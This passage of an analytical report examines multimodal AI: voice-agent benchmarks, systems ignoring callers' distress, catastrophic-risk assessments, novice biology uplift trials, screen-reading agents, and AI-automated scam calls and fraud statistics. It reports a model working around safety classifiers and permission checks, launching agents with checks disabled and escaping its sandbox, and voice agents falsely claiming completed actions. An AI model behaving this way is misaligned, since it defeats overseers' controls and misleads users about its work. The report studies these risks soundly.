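However, GPT-Realtime-2 reached its score at a high reasoning setting, where it took 2.33 seconds to start speaking. At the minimal setting it took 1.12 seconds and scored 71.8 percent, not far above GPT-4o's old result. According to the article, live conversation calls for a delay of under half a second. Much of the drop in score from speaking therefore seems to come from having to answer quickly.

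#### Getting things done by telephone

Big Bench Audio consists of isolated questions. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voice systems could also complete a job during a call. Its benchmark has 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning a purchase, changing a flight or sorting out a phone plan for a simulated caller. The system must follow the company's rules and use its software. A task normally counts as complete only if the company's records end up correct.

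GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks by text. Voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31 and 51 percent when the callers had American accents, spoke over a quiet line and never interrupted. With varied accents, background noise and interruptions, they completed between 26 and 38 percent.

GPT-5's 85 percent in writing is a demanding standard, because GPT-5 could reason at length before it replied and none of the voice systems contained GPT-5. GPT-4.1, an older model without that kind of reasoning, completed 54 percent of the tasks in writing, just 3 points more than the best voice system on a clear line. On the phone-plan tasks, xAI's voice system completed 58 percent, compared with 34 percent for GPT-4.1 in writing. Most of the gap between GPT-5 in writing and the best voice system on a clear line therefore came from GPT-5's ability to reason at length, rather than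 from the use of speech.

Two reviewers went through 91 failed calls, and the errors they found support this. In 43 of the calls, text models had completed the task but most voice systems had failed it even on a clear line. The reviewers blamed 13 of these failures on the voice system's faulty logic, 10 on mishearing and 9 on the simulated caller. In 6 others the system made something up, such as telling a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it had not.

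A system that misheard a name or email address early in the call, sometimes after the caller had spelled it out, could not confirm the caller's identity and so could not do anything else. On the retail tasks, accents cut the xAI system's success rate from 48 to 30 percent but barely affected Google's. Ray and colleagues used computer-generated accents and describe this finding as indicative only.

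#### Newer scores

These results soon became outdated. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports on its *τ-voice* page that the best voice score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent about eight months later. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a more recent benchmark, describes current voice systems as far more capable than those the earlier tests measured.

*Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) lists newer scores from the public leaderboard alongside the result of its own system. The leaderboard's figures for the older voice systems match those Ray and colleagues measured with noise, accents and interruptions, so the voice scores below are probably for those harder calls.

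| System | Design | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in writing | Text model that reasons at length | 85% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | Voice model that passes work to a text model | 81.7% |
| Pine Voice Preview | Voice model that passes work to a text model | 75.4% |
| Jarvis-Audio | Small open voice model that passes work to a text model | 69.2% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | Realtime speech model | 67.3% |
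| GPT-4.1, in writing | Text model without extended reasoning | 54% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Realtime speech model | 42.4% |
| LiveKit pipeline with GPT-4.1 | Transcription, text model, speech generation | 31.2% |

The best talking system now comes within a few points of GPT-5's written score. But GPT-6 Astra is much newer than GPT-5 and might score even higher in writing, so speaking may still lower scores somewhat. The text model is also largely responsible for the talking system's success. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses a later version of the benchmark, notes that GPT-Live-1 runs with extra instructions to hand reasoning and software use to the model behind it.

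The pipeline in the last row gives the best estimate of how much speech itself can lower the score, because it uses the same language model as the GPT-4.1 row. It scored 23 points lower than GPT-4.1 did in writing. The score fell by only about 5 points on the flight tasks, but from 76 to 29 percent on the retail tasks. The retail tasks rely most heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, which are easy to type but hard to hear correctly over a bad line.

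Pipelines can sometimes match single models. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, which tests systems in live conversations, a pipeline from the voice company ElevenLabs completed 90.5 percent of tasks. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 89.8 percent, a difference well within the margin of error, and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest rating in head-to-head comparisons, although it completed only about three-quarters of its tasks. People may prefer a system that is pleasant to talk to over one that completes more tasks.

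Among open models, speech still lags far behind text. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (October 2026) gave the same four cooperative tasks to pairs of full-duplex speech models and pairs of small text models. The text models did far better on three of them. Qwen3-8B, one of the text models, shared 74 percent of the reasons for its preferences, while the speech models shared between 34 and 47 percent.

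#### The joints between models

When a voice model passes work to a text model, the conversation continues while the text model works, which creates a problem that neither model has alone. For example, a caller might ask for a game and a shopping list, then say, "Make it sixty dollars." The voice model has the conversation but not the state of each task, and the text model has only its own task. The system may therefore change the wrong task or answer a question the caller has withdrawn.

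Wang and colleagues wrote software to keep track of this. It stores every request with a version number, uses a separate decision model to determine which task a new remark refers to, and discards results for versions that the user has replaced. They compared it with an existing coordination program from Alibaba, using the same voice model in front and the same text model behind. The system completed 29 of 278 τ-Voice tasks with Alibaba's program and 192 with theirs.

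With two other voice models, the software added far fewer tasks, raising the totals from 29 to 38 and from 2 to 33, so the gain depends heavily on the voice model. In every case, the gain came from ordinary engineering between the voice model and the text model, neither of which became more intelligent. Evaluators who test each part separately would miss this gain, as would anyone who assumes that only a single native network can get more out of combining sight, speech and text.

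### Hearing distress and ignoring it

A native voice model is supposed to be better than a pipeline at understanding meaning that the words do not carry. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*. They gave three telephone jobs to GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. In each job, the caller's words and voice called for opposite actions.

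In one job, the system was an emergency dispatcher returning a call that had cut off. The caller was crying but said everything was fine. In another, it was a bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer, which the customer authorised in a frightened voice. In the third, it was recruiting volunteers, and the person on the line agreed to help in an obviously sarcastic tone. The researchers also ran each job with a caller who used the same opening words but sounded calm or sincere. They ran every version five times with each system, for 120 calls in total.

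The systems acted on the words in 119 of the 120 calls. The exception was a call in which GPT-Realtime-2 did not approve the frightened customer's transfer. All four systems hung up on the crying caller every time. The recruiter signed up every sarcastic volunteer, although it was instructed to listen for whether the person really wanted to take part.

Three of the four systems could distinguish the emotional recordings from the plain ones. When the researchers played them the callers' opening lines and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, they answered yes far more often for the emotional recordings. A text model that received only the words never reported distress or fear. Information about the caller's state had therefore reached these three systems, but it had almost no influence on their decisions. The fourth system, the smaller Qwen model, was poor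 at telling the recordings apart and made the same decisions as the others.

Explicit instructions partly solved the problem. When the researchers told the bank officer not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the voice suggested pressure, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 frightened calls and still approved most of the calm ones. A milder instruction to pay attention to how the customer sounded led GPT-Realtime-2 to escalate calm and frightened calls equally often. Even the stronger instruction failed in 19 of 20 calls with the crying caller. The systems still hung up, although they mentioned the distress more often.

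Bartelds and colleagues used computer-generated voices, and five calls per condition are too few to rank the systems or to measure the effect of an instruction precisely. These limitations matter little for a result as uniform as 119 out of 120. Five human listeners also recognised the intended emotion in every emotional clip. The study came out in June 2026, before GPT-Live, so it does not show whether a system that passes decisions to a text model does better. Such a system could do worse, because the text model may receive only the words.

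The researchers mention two explanations from earlier work. Most speech models start from a text model and may still rely mostly on words. The part that processes sound may also lose vocal detail before it reaches the language model, which may not use all of what remains. Under either explanation, connecting a microphone directly to the reasoning network makes tone available but doesn't ensure that the network uses it. Asking the model to respond to fear in a voice can make it more likely to do so, so a system's default behaviour may understate what it can do.

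*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) includes a similar test of whether a system notices when a caller's tone contradicts an apparent "yes". The paper found that conversational skill and a natural voice do not always go together. GPT-Realtime-2 came close to the leader on interaction measures but was not among the five most natural-sounding systems, so how human a system sounds is a poor guide to how much it has understood.

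### Seeing reliably

For images, the hard part is often getting the information into the model correctly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had answered wrongly. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average for those five dropped to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question.

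Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. If a model misreads a dial or miscounts the objects on a table, any further reasoning starts from wrong facts. The 73 percent figure depends on which questions the researchers chose, so the share in everyday use may differ. But it suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 perceive images less reliably than they reason.

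Cheng and colleagues found almost the reverse in nine open models. The models correctly answered 94.7 percent of simple questions about a video, such as what somebody said or held. The researchers then took only the facts that all nine models had got right and wrote questions that required combining two or three of them across sound and picture. Accuracy fell to 64.1 percent with two facts and 62.3 percent with three. Since the models had already identified each fact correctly, the errors came from combining them.

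The two findings are compatible if reasoning improves faster than visual recognition. A weaker model recognises simple things in an image but cannot connect them. Once a model connects them well, most of its remaining mistakes come from misreading the image. This would also fit the result that text training improves reasoning but not visual recognition. However, the two studies used different kinds of questions, so they are only loosely comparable.

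With live video, the facts may also change before the answer arrives. Wang and colleagues built a version of their system that watches a video game and advises the player. A teammate who is alive when the player asks whether to advance may be dead two seconds later, so the system gives each visual fact an expiry time and drops or interrupts advice based on an outdated one. Its quickest answers begin about 2.2 seconds after the question, which is fast enough for many practical tasks but slow for combat in a game.

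### Better reasoning or more information?

A gain from joint training counts as better reasoning if it remains when the model is tested without images or sound. By that standard, joint training has modestly improved spatial planning and perhaps scientific explanation. It has not made small models better at reasoning in general, and only a few companies could afford the experiments that could show whether it does so for large models.

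Most of the other gains come from new access to information or to existing abilities. A model with a camera can work on a problem that its user cannot put into words, and GPT-Live lets a caller use the intelligence of an existing text model. Such access can still determine whether a task succeeds. The capability view therefore holds for particular tasks that were limited by a lack of information or speed. How strongly it holds for those tasks depends on how accurately the system perceives and whether it acts on what it perceives, and in 2026 both were uneven.

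The evidence gives little reason to think all this has to happen inside one network. A voice model working with a separate text model has the best τ-Voice score in the October list. A native model's clearest advantage is in the rhythm of conversation, and potentially in tone, but a well-built pipeline of separate models can match it at many other jobs. A rule that applied only to single multimodal networks would therefore leave out some of the most capable products.

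## Do sight and speech bring AI closer to enabling a catastrophe?

In August 2024, OpenAI concluded that giving GPT-4o a voice had not brought it noticeably closer to enabling a catastrophe. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety document, says that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase Preparedness risks". These are the risks covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking abilities that could contribute to catastrophic harm, which at the time covered four kinds of risk.

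| Risk | Rating | What OpenAI measured | Form of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Success at 172 hacking exercises | Text |
| Biological threats | Low | Answers to questions about creating a biological threat | Text |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Changes in people's political opinions | Text and audio |
| Autonomy | Low | Ability to copy itself, gain resources and do AI research | Text |

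The overall rating is the highest of the four, so GPT-4o counted as medium risk.

### What the 2024 tests covered

OpenAI tested only persuasion in audio, and rated GPT-4o's voice low risk and its written text borderline medium. The other three ratings come from written tests. Given ten attempts at each hacking exercise, GPT-4o completed 19 percent of the high-school-level exercises, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. In 100 attempts, it never succeeded in copying itself to another computer and running there, though it completed some of the steps.

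The biology test was a small randomised trial in which experts and novices answered questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. This design can separate the model's ability from its refusals. No group used the model's voice, so the trial provides no evidence about speech.

OpenAI could have run such tests in audio, since it used a voice generator to convert other written tests into speech and check the model's general knowledge and refusals. It also gave more than 100 outside testers access to the model, some with audio, images and video. Their topics included natural science, but they explored freely, and the card gives no success rates for dangerous tasks from their work.

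METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, also assessed GPT-4o. The PDF version of the card, as OpenAI published it that August, describes 86 tasks in 31 families, covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and computer use, and reports no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. METR's own account lists 77 tasks in 30 families, and the web version of the card also has 77 tasks. METR ranks GPT-4o above GPT-4 Turbo, at about the level of people given 30 minutes per task, with a wide margin of error. The PDF and METR's account may not conflict, since they use different comparison models and sets of tasks.

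Neither account is evidence about sight or speech, because METR's agent could only run commands, run Python programs and submit an answer. One task involved identifying monkey species from sound recordings. GPT-4o can take in sound, but the agent had to train a separate program to classify the recordings.

OpenAI's conclusion about voice is probably still right, for a reason the tests did not examine. Speech adds little information to a hacking exercise or a question about biology, and GPT-4o reasoned much worse aloud than in writing. If the model could not give dangerous help in writing, it was unlikely to do so by talking. This argument is weaker for images, which can contain information the user cannot put into words. According to a footnote in the PDF, most of the Preparedness tests focused on text and vision, but the results for hacking, biology and autonomy do not compare the model's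 performance with and without images.

### The assessment of GPT-Live

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live reaches a similar conclusion about its newer voice models. The company's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither of the two models, working alone, could plausibly count as High in any of the three categories OpenAI now tracks: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, the only catastrophic risk it tested in audio in 2024.

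The card relies more on argument than on tests. OpenAI did not run its self-improvement tests because it considers the voice models less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of its text models. For cybersecurity, it notes that the models cannot run code and have few tools of their own. The card gives no scores for dangerous abilities in biology or hacking.

This is reasonable if the danger comes from general intelligence, since a weaker model with a voice should not be able to do what a stronger text model cannot. It would fail only for a harm that depends on sound or timing, and designing a pathogen or finding a software flaw does not seem to depend on either. The assessment does not cover sight, because the GPT-Live models do not accept images.

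However, users rarely get the voice model alone. It hands difficult requests to a text model, and OpenAI relies on that model's safeguards to handle them safely. The text model can now be GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

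A product like this can therefore become much more dangerous without any change to its voice. A person who talks to Astra gets help from a text model that was already available in writing. If speech adds to the risk of a cyberattack, it does so by bringing in more users, which would support the deployment view, or by weakening the safeguards, which would support the safeguard view. The assessment of the voice model alone cannot measure either effect.

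Astra's card reports a test in which OpenAI gave the model forbidden requests that combined text and pictures and measured how often it responded safely. This measures p, the share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards, but not whether a picture would make the model's help more useful to someone who got past them.

### Can a picture help where words fail?

Practical laboratory work is the strongest example for the capability view. Many experiments fail in ways that an experienced scientist would recognise at a glance, but a novice may not know which features matter or what to call them. A photograph could supply this information and let a model with extensive biological knowledge help with the experiment itself.

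GPT-4o already had some of this ability in 2024. Testers found that it could sometimes interpret contamination in bacterial growth from an image, but it also misread scientific terms and made frequent errors with complicated figures. A confident misreading could be worse for a novice than no answer, because it sends the next attempt in the wrong direction.

#### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology experiments and include images. In the usual format, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false one. A random guess would have a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with 4 statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with 10.

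In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used this test and seven others to compare novices with and without AI. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. Ten people without a scientific background answered the virology questions, alternating between tasks with access to several leading models and tasks with only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues.

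Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives more recent scores for models working alone. Its scores come from a separate run of the test, so small differences from the earlier scores mean little.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with the internet and mid-2025 AI | 27.7% |
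| Claude Opus 5 alone | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 alone | 59% |

Novices scored far below the experts without AI and slightly above them with it. But in this test and others, novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best model in the test's original study had already outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

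The differences among the Claude models are too small to matter. On the older version of Anthropic's test, Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 scored 56 percent, but Mythos 5 scored higher on the recently updated version. The gap between the models and the experts is far larger.

These scores are impressive, but they may not be due to sight. A model may answer a question about an image by recognising what is in it, or by working out the answer from the accompanying text and its knowledge of virology. Telling these apart requires testing the same model on the same questions with and without the images, and none of the scores above comes from such a test.

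Two other results raise the possibility that models can answer many of these questions from the text alone. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from OpenAI, reports results on 350 virology questions from SecureBio that it calls multimodal. All the models tested, including OpenAI's two open ones, scored above the human average of 40 percent. That average is not comparable with the 22 percent above, because the human baselines come from different versions of the test. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model built for programming did roughly as well as experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The descriptions of these two tests don't make clear whether the models received the images. If they did not, the text alone was enough for them to roughly match or beat the human baseline.

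Even removing the images would not fully show how much they help a novice, because experts wrote the accompanying text. In an invented example, a model answers 58 percent of questions correctly with a photograph, 54 percent with an expert's description instead and 35 percent with a novice's. The photograph then adds 4 points for an expert but 23 for a novice. A test that removed the images and kept the expert's wording would measure a gain close to 4 points, but the 23-point gain is the one that matters for misuse.

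The test could also exaggerate the value of sight, because it supplies a clear picture of the relevant thing and a sensible question about it. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, photograph the right part and judge whether the answer makes sense.

#### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of what novices can achieve in the laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled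 the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. Participants with AI also got further through most procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI makes success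 less likely.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the main measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Contamination seems to have been minor. Only four people in the internet group reported using AI, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

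All participants had been introduced to the models' vision tools beforehand, and the AI group could upload images. About 60 percent of that group uploaded at least one. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The odds ratio was 0.95 (1 means no relationship), with a plausible range from 0.59 to 1.52.

This is weak evidence against the value of images because participants chose whether to use them. People may take photographs mainly when an experiment is going badly, so images could help a great deal even if the people who used them most did no better than anyone else. The same problem affects the finding that people who used AI more overall did not succeed significantly more often.

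The overall result sets a rough limit on how much images helped. Any help from images is included in AI's total effect, which was probably modest, so images cannot have added more than that unless the written help made participants perform worse. This limit applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and it could be much higher now.

Other details suggest that sight was not the main obstacle. Participants struggled most with AI in a task that involved assembling DNA, where the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A camera would not prevent these mistakes, because they are in written information. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices could not tell good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's experts noticed a similar problem with the much newer Mythos 5.1, whose errors tended to go uncorrected unless the user knew enough to challenge them. Photographs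 don't help users check a model's solution, even though they can make up for a poor description of the problem.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. If novices learn practical skills best by watching, the capability they lack may be visual output from an AI system that could show them a movement or mark the right spot on a live view of their work. Hong and colleagues mention such a system as a possible direction. However, YouTube is already available to everyone, so the system would add risk only to the extent that its demonstrations fit the person's problem better than an ordinary video.

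To isolate the effect of images, a trial would need one group with text-only AI and another with AI that also accepts photographs. Suppose that blocking photographs lowered success at growing cells from 69 to 59 percent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference would take about 360 people in each group, so each group would be more than twice the size of the whole Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies, including work by the UK AI Security Institute, as small or short by comparison.

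#### What has changed since the trial

Developers now take the danger from written help much more seriously than OpenAI did in 2024. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it finds it hard to judge with full confidence whether the model can. It does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind.

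The virology test is only a small part of the evidence for this. Anthropic used three automated tests of help with known biological weapons and describes only the virology test as multimodal. In another, which involved long planning tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. Biology experts who worked with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading expert.

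If this assessment is right, text alone may already give an attempt some chance of success, so sight doesn't have to create that chance. More attempts or weaker safeguards would then be enough to raise the expected harm, as with telephone fraud. The capability view remains plausible for laboratory work, where a photograph is more likely to help than a voice, but the evidence so far supports it only weakly.

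### What an agent gains by reading a screen

A catastrophe could also come from an AI agent that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. An agent is a system that carries out a series of actions with software tools. Early agents worked mostly in text, writing commands and programs. Many now also operate a computer as a person does. The agent receives a picture of the screen, decides where to click or what to type, and repeats this with a new picture until the task is done.

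The ability to read screens could matter because much software has no convenient way for another program to control it. An agent limited to text tools can work only with systems that someone has connected to it, while an agent that reads screens can in principle use anything an employee can. In the accounting of expected harm, this would mainly raise h, because a misbehaving agent could reach more systems and do more damage.

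Agents have become good at using computers. In a Hacker News discussion of the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a commenter lists a score of 85.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday tasks in desktop software. The figure is second-hand, but it fits Anthropic's later statement that computer use was among the areas where version 5.1 improved most. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings for unauthorised transactions, lost data, excessive access and attempts to get around controls, and found these significantly less often than with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The tests suggest the kinds of harm a badly behaved agent could do through an ordinary screen.

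But the abilities that developers worry about most do not require images. An agent that tried to escape control would have to copy files, run servers, get around security and perhaps improve its own code, and it could do all of this with written commands. Astra's Critical rating is for finding and exploiting security flaws. When GPT-4o failed to copy itself in 2024, it could usually complete individual steps but got stuck on simple mistakes that seeing the screen would not have fixed, such as using a piece of software incorrectly.

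Recent incidents also involved ordinary software tools. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with those checks disabled. In outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its closed environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rates that last incident as low in severity and found that in the internal cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. None of the incidents, as Anthropic describes them, required the model to see an image.

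Anthropic considers an agent potentially dangerous in this way if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive systems, and it can pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing. The larger effect of reading screens may be on how much people rely on agents and how much access they give them. An agent that reads screens can use a company's existing software without special connections, so more companies are likely to use agents and give them employees' accounts. Reading screens has little direct effect on the ability to pursue or hide a goal. This is closer to the deployment view than to the capability view.

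An 85 percent success rate on desktop tasks does not show how many of those tasks the same model could complete with commands alone. To find out, a developer could give one agent the same consequential tasks three times, with text tools, with screenshots, and with both. The tasks it completed only when it had screenshots would show what sight adds. Neither METR's 2024 evaluation nor the OSWorld score provides this comparison. It would be far easier to run than a laboratory trial because it needs no volunteers and the tasks can take place in a simulated company.

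## Do fraud and surveillance become easier when one system can see, hear and speak?

Telephone fraud and stalking were common long before multimodal AI. Speech recognition, chatbots, synthetic voices, cameras and face search, the parts an AI system needs for either, were also already sold separately. So the main question for these harms is the integration effect, meaning what combining the parts in one product adds.

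### Scam calls without a human caller

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), Fang, Bowman and Kang of the University of Illinois connected GPT-4o's voice to a web browser and had the system attempt five kinds of scam, five times each. It succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts, or 36 percent. It stole the login to an email account in 60 percent of attempts and moved money out of a bank account in 20 percent. The bank transfer took 26 browser actions and about three minutes.

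A successful call cost less than $0.75 on average, not counting failed calls. Failures matter most for the bank transfer, the hardest scam, which worked one time in five. A successful transfer call cost $2.51, so if failed calls cost as much as successful ones, the total was about $12.50 per success, which is still trivial compared with what most bank accounts hold.

A researcher played a deliberately gullible victim, so the study shows that the model could do the clerical work of a scam while talking, but not whether it could persuade anyone. For many of the scams, most failures happened because the model misheard something, such as a username or password. Voice systems have since become much better at completing tasks by telephone, so the 36 percent success rate is now largely outdated.

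In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could persuade people to reveal secrets over the phone ("vishing" is phishing by voice). Their system, ViKing, called 240 paid volunteers who were playing the secretary of an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls, and in one of them ViKing tried to obtain a fictitious secret: the chief executive's direct number, a password or a social security number. The volunteers did not know that the callers were machines or that one of them was a fraudster.

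Fifty-two percent gave up the secret. The rate was 77 percent among those told only to behave professionally and 33 percent among those given the strongest warning, which included the fact that the company had already suffered such attacks.

These rates may be higher than they would be in real life, because the volunteers had nothing of their own to lose and were paid to help callers. The trial also had no human caller for comparison, so it can't show uplift, and a competent human fraudster might have done better or worse than 52 percent.

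ViKing was a pipeline of separate commercial services for telephony, transcription, language and speech, while the Illinois agent used a single voice model. The two tools were similar, and together they cover both of the designs that the integration effect compares.

| | ViKing (separate services) | Illinois agent (one voice model) |
|---|---|---|
| Code the researchers wrote | About 1,000 lines | 1,051 lines |
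| Cost per minute of a scam call | About 21 cents | 6 to 15 cents for four scams, 82 cents for the bank transfer |
| Person on the line | Volunteer playing a secretary | Researcher playing a gullible victim |
| Result | 52% gave up a secret | 36% of attempts succeeded |

The tasks were too different for the success rates to be compared. The programming effort can be roughly compared, and it was nearly the same, even though the Illinois agent also had to operate a browser. The single model may have been cheaper per minute, but saving a few cents would hardly decide whether somebody commits fraud. Newer voice products probably save more programming than GPT-4o did in 2024.

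The clearest advantage of a single voice model is a shorter delay. In three-quarters of ViKing's calls, the average pause before a reply was 2.1 seconds or less, but even two seconds is long for a conversation. ViKing also interrupted people who were spelling something out or looking something up. When the researchers revealed afterwards that the callers were AI, 82 percent of the volunteers said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. A model that replies in a third of a second, or listens while it talks, would remove much of what showed people that ViKing was an AI.

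A smoother conversation would probably help a fraudster somewhat, but it is less clear that it would produce many more victims. Half the volunteers gave up the secret despite the pauses, so many must have done so while suspecting that they were talking to a machine. Honest companies also use automated callers, so people who recognise a machine may not suspect fraud. Volunteers who rated the voice as more realistic were more likely to disclose the secret, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2 where 1 is perfect.

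### Copying a familiar voice

Voice cloning and live AI conversation are separate capabilities. In a "distress" scam, the victim hears what sounds like a grandchild or another relative in trouble, which a criminal can fake with a cloned voice and no language model. An automated conversation needs both speech and a language model, but the voice doesn't have to sound like any particular person.

Synthetic voices alone are already convincing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners could not reliably tell AI-generated clips of scam calls from recordings of people. They tended to accept AI clips as human when the clips contained hesitations and breathing, and they mistook some real people for machines because their voices sounded monotonous or too flawless.

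This seems to conflict with the ViKing experiment, in which most volunteers said they had recognised the AI. ViKing used older voice technology, which may fully explain the difference. But a conversation also gives listeners more clues than a clip does, such as interruptions and the timing of replies. If timing is the remaining clue, integrated voice models matter more for automated conversations than for cloned voices.

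For distress scams, an ordinary consumer assistant is a worse tool than a dedicated voice-cloning program. OpenAI's preset voices are meant to prevent cloning, although GPT-4o sometimes imitated a user's voice unintentionally in testing. Combining capabilities in one system may therefore reduce the risk of this kind of fraud.

Reported losses are also small. Americans told the FBI they lost just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, according to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the annual summary from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

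### What victims report

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. It received 1,008,597 complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. Complaints that mentioned AI therefore made up about 2 percent of all complaints and accounted for 4 percent of losses.

| Type of fraud | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 | 2025 losses with AI mentioned | AI share |
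|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $6,571m | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2,770m | $3,047m | $30m | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $1,465m | $2,135m | $19m | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $672m | $929m | $19m | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $406m | $798m | $7m | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for about 70 percent of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, criminals use AI in these schemes to quickly generate thousands of different conversations and to fake videos and voices of celebrities or executives. Most of this requires a text chatbot or a video generator rather than a system that can hold a spoken conversation.

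The FBI's category of call centre fraud, in which scammers pose as support staff or officials, is the closest match to automated calling. Losses in this category rose by 57 percent in a year, an increase of about $1.06 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI account for $27 million in losses. Even if none of those losses would have occurred without AI, they would explain only 2.5 percent of the increase.

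Victims often can't tell that AI was involved, so these figures are undercounts, though it is hard to say by how much. The FBI treats the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud as proof that many victims fail to recognise AI, but the same gap would appear if most investment fraud didn't use it. If the true figure for call centre fraud involving AI were ten times the reported one, AI would be involved in about 9 percent of all call centre fraud losses. That is a lot of money, but human callers would still account for most of the losses.

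The FBI isolated AI-related losses for the first time in this report, so there is no earlier year to compare with. The figures also predate the full-duplex voice products of 2026. They strongly suggest that telephone fraud can grow very fast without much visible AI, but are weak evidence of how current voice models will affect it.

The complaints also suggest that ViKing's volunteers were younger than typical victims. Their average age was 37, whereas older adults suffered $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Age made no significant difference in the trial, but the oldest volunteer was only 68.

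### Putting a name to a stranger's face

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system called I-XRAY that identified strangers through Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that the system could use a person's face to find their name, phone number and home address. The students said they wanted to raise awareness of the risk, and they did not release their code.

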